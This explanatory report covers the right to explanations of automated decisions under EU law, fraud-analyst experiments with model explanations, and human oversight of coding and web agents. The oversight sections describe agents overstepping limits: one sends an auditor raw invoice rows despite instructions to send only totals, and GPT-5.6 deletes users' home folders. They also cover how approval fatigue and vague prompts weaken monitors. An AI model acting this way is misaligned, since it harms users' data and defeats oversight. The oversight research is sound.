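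The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. The agency later gave her information that showed very good credit, which appeared to contradict the decision it was meant to explain.

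The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person has the right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's summary of the ruling, suggests telling people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

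Mestre and colleagues would compute explanations of this kind only for disputed or reviewed payments. That delay is workable because the GDPR normally allows a month. Abolfadl argues that Article 22 requires a company to capture the explanation at the time of the decision, but that goes further than the Article's text or the ruling. A company could comply by saving the inputs and the model and computing the explanation later, as long as the explanation describes the procedure the company actually used. It may need those records for years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

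Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part, if those decisions relied on the output of a high-risk system and seriously affected someone. It applies to the systems listed in Annex III, except those used as safety components in critical infrastructure. The list includes credit scoring but exempts the detection of financial fraud, so most payment monitors would fall outside it.

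As the Act is written, the right to an explanation in Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone many of the duties for high-risk systems. The amended text of *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and postpones only three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a list of the amendment's changes, does not mention it.

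However, the postponed sections include Article 6, which determines whether a system counts as high-risk. For systems in Annex III, Article 6 applies only from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system whose decisions it must explain. A person seeking an explanation could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the EU chose not to change Article 86's date.

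*EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that an organisation using a system depends on the developer's instructions for the information it needs to explain a decision. Article 13 requires developers to supply those instructions, but the amendment also postponed that article. So although the right formally applies now, it is probably of limited use before December 2027.

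### What mass-produced statements tell people

The Digital Services Act leaves the least time for an explanation and covers by far the most decisions. Kaushal and colleagues studied ten days of Transparency Database records from 2023, which contain 131 million statements of reasons. People cannot write 13 million statements a day, so platforms rely on prepared text.

Much of that text contains no details about the individual case. The database has a required field for the facts behind a decision, with room for thousands of characters. Google Shopping filled this field with the same paragraph in 99.5% of its statements, listing the kinds of information it considers when reviewing any account or product. TikTok used one standard sentence in 98.5% of its statements. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences each, one for content and one for accounts. The sentence for content reads: "This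 content was determined to violate terms of use". Google's paragraph is about eight times as long as Facebook's sentence but contains no more information about the case.

The field for the legal or contractual basis is not much more informative. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) examined 156 million statements from social media platforms and found that 99.8% cited the platform's own terms, not a law. X was the exception and reported all its decisions as concerning illegal content. But Kaushal and colleagues found that the most common legal ground X gave was "NsfwAdultContent", which is X's own label, not the name of a law.

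Brandes took a more recent sample of one statement from each of 25 platforms, nearly all from a single day in November 2026. Eighteen of the statements had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. In one of the few clear explanations, the platform named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but did not use. Another platform had filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty", and a third admitted that it had copied in the wrong date so that the database would accept its statement.

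Brandes's sample is very small, and a language model graded it before Brandes checked the grades, but the results support the earlier findings. Kaushal and colleagues counted every statement equally, so Google Shopping dominated their data. Brandes also found that most of the text was generic when every platform, including small national marketplaces, counted equally.

These studies may underestimate what users learn. The public database omits the moderated content, but users know what they posted, so even the label "hate speech" may be enough for them to identify the offending sentence in a short comment. The same label would be much less helpful for an hour-long video. The database also has no field for how to appeal, although Article 17 requires platforms to give users that information.

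Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, examined whether the database's 17 categories match the rules that platforms enforce. They describe an earlier attempt to link TikTok's statements to particular clauses in its terms, but the links often explained little because both the statements and the clauses were too broad. Ranucci and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 read 447 policy documents from 31 services and assign the database's categories to each passage.

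The catch-all category for other violations of the platform's terms received 21.4% of the assignments, more than any other category. This is weak evidence because a human reader who checked 75 passages agreed with only about 30% of the specific categories the model had assigned. The list of categories is better evidence, since the catch-all includes age restrictions and prohibited goods, which also appear under the categories for protecting minors and for unsafe products. A platform that removes a listing for a banned product could correctly choose either the catch-all or the unsafe products category. Ranucci and colleagues suggest adding a required field for the kind of rule, such as a ban on harmful content or a condition for opening a seller's account.

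They also overstate the problem by writing that over 99.8% of statements use the catch-all category. That figure comes from a separate field, which records whether the decision depended on a law or on the platform's terms. In Drolsbach and Pröllochs's data, 49% of statements said the content fell outside the scope of the platform's service, which is similarly vague, but 28.5% cited illegal or harmful speech and 8.8% cited sexual content.

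The database is more useful to researchers than to the people whose content platforms remove. Truong and colleagues used its dates to estimate how long illegal posts stay online, and other fields show which platforms automate their decisions. Researchers can learn this from millions of short entries even if none contains a good explanation. However, they have to wait for the entries, because platforms uploaded statements about newer content an average of 9.6 days after the decision, and rely on dates that platforms may have entered carelessly.

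Platforms can explain automated decisions in specific terms. AliExpress also made most of its decisions automatically, but it told sellers, for example, that they had selected the wrong brand name for a particular product. It gave detailed explanations in about 173,000 statements about illegal content, but most were in Chinese, which many European users could not have read.

Computation is not much of an obstacle either. A language model that generates 100 tokens a second could write a specific 100-token statement in one second, so about 150 copies running constantly could write 13 million a day. Reading the content and checking for invented reasons would take more computation, but the total would still be small for companies of this size. They may keep their statements vague because a specific reason gives users something to dispute and helps rule-breakers work out what to change.

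## How people use explanations when time is short

A specific reason takes time to write and to read. For a reviewer with hundreds of cases a day, it is worth reading only if it leads to better or faster decisions. Two experiments tested whether it does, with professional fraud analysts and real orders from an online retailer.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

A random forest scores each of the retailer's orders from 0 to 1,000. The system approves orders that score below 500 (82% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3%). Analysts review most of the rest, so they mainly see orders with uncertain predictions.

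In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave such orders to three analysts in three stages. The analysts first saw only the details of each order, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation of the score as well. Each explanation listed the six features that had affected the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another feature attribution method for tree models. The researchers chose the orders so that half were fraudulent.

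| Information shown | Orders | Correct decisions | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 seconds |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 seconds |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 seconds |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 seconds |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 seconds |

The score saved about 15 seconds per order, but analysts using it were barely more accurate than chance. Explanations recovered 5.5 to 8.7 percentage points of accuracy. The follow-up paper calls those gains significant, but they were not statistically significant. The analysts were still most accurate without any help from the model. Half the orders were fraudulent, which may have lowered their accuracy, since analysts who expect fraud to be rare will approve too many orders. They missed at least 64% of the fraud in every condition.

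*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. It restored the real fraud rate of 15% among reviewed orders and let analysts escalate doubtful orders to a senior colleague. It used 500 orders per condition and added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

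They also counted money, because some mistakes cost more than others. For a $100 order, they assumed that approving fraud costs the retailer $300, including the risk of penalties from card processors. Declining a legitimate order costs $80 on average, since there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 of future purchases. This gives

revenue lost = (3 · value of fraud approved + 0.8 · value of legitimate orders declined) / (4 · value of all legitimate orders)

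The 4 covers both each legitimate sale and the future purchases it may lead to. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for this measure. Approving every order would be 85% accurate, better than the analysts managed in any condition, but it would lose about 13% of revenue if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value.

| Information shown | Revenue lost | Fraud caught | Escalated | Mean time | Mean time without escalations |
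|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

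The mean times include ten minutes for each escalated order, to allow for the senior analyst's work. The last column subtracts those ten minutes.

None of the differences in lost revenue was statistically significant. The score cut the mean time by 28 seconds, about 22 of which came from fewer escalations. Adding a real explanation to the score added 6 to 16 seconds, a significant slowdown for SHAP and TreeInterpreter but not for LIME. When escalations are excluded, analysts took about as long with random features as with real explanations, so they probably spent much of the extra time reading whatever was on the screen.

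One person could handle about 70 orders an hour with the score alone, at 51.3 seconds per order, and about 53 with SHAP, at 67.3 seconds. Excluding the senior analyst's time, the rates are about 94 and 75. If 50 orders arrived each hour, the average time to a decision under the earlier queueing formula would be about 3 minutes with the score alone and 17 minutes with SHAP.

The results from three analysts show that explanations can slow experienced people down without an obvious benefit, but the sample is too small to show how analysts in general would respond. In interviews, one analyst said they double-checked the explanations, while another stopped using those that made no sense and worked faster as a result. Less experienced analysts might gain more from explanations.

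Each condition also had only about 75 fraudulent orders, so SHAP's true effect on the share of fraud caught could be anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 5. A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the experiment does not establish that SHAP made the analysts miss more fraud.

The analysts went through the conditions in order, starting with the details alone, so practice may account for part of the speedup from the score, but it cannot explain why they then slowed down. They had fewer orders to review than in live work, so they were under less time pressure. Busier analysts might skip the explanations, which would save time but remove any benefit. One analyst suggested putting all the important details in one window to avoid scrolling, which might help more than adding another list to read.

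### Approval fatigue

A fraud analyst's main job is to review orders, while a developer has to judge an agent's permission prompts, most of them harmless, in the middle of other work. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve such prompts without much thought after seeing many of them.

In the experiment described earlier, Anthropic planted one dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They stopped 13.6% of the planted commands, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89%. The table shows how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

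| | Tester stopped the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little as a second check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so letting either the testers or the classifier block a command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall in the testers' detection rate from about 17% to 5% over a session compares different people at different points. The classifier's rate did not fall in this way. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. The study is also limited because Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and the testers had little at stake. Anthropic did not report false-alarm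 rates for the testers or the classifier, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Even so, these limits can't easily explain such a large gap between the testers and the classifier. Anthropic's usage data also suggest that many developers dislike reviewing permission prompts. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. But users who skip prompts may still supervise the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often.

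Reviewers of finished code may become less careful too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely cause of the rise in approval rates, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because reviewers who find nothing wrong have little to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the study did not measure code quality directly. Approval of changes written by people did not rise over the same months. This is evidence against a general drop in standards, but it is equally consistent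 with agents improving and with reviewers becoming careless about agents' changes.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. This could be sensible if those actions were harmless. But developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who knew of none, so warning people about the danger may not be enough.

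### What an approval prompt shows

Some prompts give people little reason to look closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about how agents handled files and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code the script contains.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better prompt helps. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into report.csv and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, so the problem is visible only in the earlier step.

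Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, judged 12 requests each. Half of the requests were malicious.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
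| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt included a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and the steps that proved it were highlighted. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the consequence saved about five seconds compared with the log. Its effect on unsafe approvals is uncertain, with an estimated fall of 8 percentage points and a plausible range from a fall of 20 to a rise of 4. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

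A monitor can compute the consequence quickly by recording which files the agent used to make each new file, then tracing an attachment back to its sources. Hossain and colleagues measured a median delay of 24 milliseconds per check, with no call to a language model. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of violations. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the experiment did not test how they would react to a wrong one.

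Reviewers took 17 seconds longer to read the fullest prompt than the short description, but they approved about 31 fewer of every 100 unsafe requests. If a monitor chooses which actions to show, and one in six is harmful, preventing one unsafe approval takes about five and a half minutes of extra reading. If people review every action and one in 10,000 is harmful, it takes about 150 hours. The real figures would probably be higher, because reviewers who seldom see a malicious request are less likely to stay alert. Fuller explanations are therefore a reasonable use of attention for flagged actions, but not for every action.

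### Confidence without accuracy

Explanations can also encourage over-reliance, where people accept an AI system's output when it is wrong. The fraud analysts in the second experiment said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 27% to 36% with a real explanation. They were most sure with LIME, which was also the condition where they lost the most revenue. They recognised that the random and irrelevant explanations were poor, but did not escalate more orders when shown them.

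Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found a similar problem with records of an agent's actions. They studied Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows users a running account of its steps. In one task, people used it to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer despite human supervision.

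The researchers then designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A description of the process can hide a mistake in carrying it out, such as reading the wrong price.

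A clearer record can still save time when someone needs to look up a fact. With *AgentGUI* (2026), a display for long agent runs, eight people took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about what an agent had done, compared with 145 seconds with an existing tool. But it is easier to find out what an agent did than to judge whether it was acceptable.

Visible failures seem to get people's attention more reliably than descriptions do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants often missed defects that passed the automatic checks and stayed confident, but they readily noticed faulty code when a check failed. In the researchers' earlier interviews, people said they checked less when they were rushing or after the agent had succeeded repeatedly. A monitor's flag could work like a failed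 check if false alarms are rare enough for people to take it seriously.

More thinking time does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated longer when the stakes were higher, but tended to follow wrong advice more often. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the style of an explanation changed how often people relied on the AI but not their overall accuracy. People responded most slowly to the most persuasive style. The timer started only once the whole explanation had appeared, so the full delay would also include the wait for the text.

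### Reviewing plans or single actions

People might use their attention better if they made fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of prompts for single actions. Answering 200 prompts at 16 seconds each takes nearly an hour, while a developer could read one plan properly in five minutes.

The difference in rejection rates is weak evidence that people examine plans more carefully, though. A plan contains many steps, and a user may reject it over any one of them. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, they would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time. Users also reject plans to ask for a different design, which has nothing to do with safety and takes little effort before the work has started. Those who ask for a plan may also be more careful than average or have harder tasks.

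In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents on live websites, with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants were not much better at stopping those that still occurred. Agreeing on a plan may therefore prevent misunderstandings without making people better at noticing mistakes later.

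Reading a plan while the agent is working can distract supervisors. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks. But eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

A plan also leaves out the details that can make an action dangerous. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the arguments of a single call. In the sessions where GPT-5.6 mistakenly deleted users' home folders, a plan to create a temporary folder and later delete it would have looked harmless. Each action therefore still needs an automatic check, even after someone approves the plan. An approved plan might make that check more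 accurate, because most of the misses Anthropic examined in auto mode came from misjudging what the user had agreed to.

### Disputed decisions and faults in the monitor

The fraud experiments measured quick first decisions, and explanations may be more valuable when someone disputes a decision. A customer can explain that an unfamiliar delivery address belongs to a relative, but only if the retailer reveals that the address affected the decision. The person handling the appeal can then spend minutes checking that specific claim.

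Limiting explanations to disputed cases would also remove most of the reading. At the 16 extra seconds per order measured for SHAP, an analyst with 400 orders a day would spend nearly two hours reading explanations. Reading them for only 20 disputed orders would take about five minutes.

Developers can use explanations to find faults in the monitor, and fixing one fault may improve thousands of later decisions. In the first fraud experiment, one feature appeared in almost 90% of LIME's explanations, while TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45%. The fraud model might have depended too heavily on LIME's most common feature, or LIME's explanations might have been inaccurate. The two methods shared only 23.5% of their chosen features on average, so a developer would have to test the model directly to find out which was true. A developer who compares several hundred explanations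 could easily see such a pattern, which an analyst who spends less than a minute on each order is unlikely to notice.
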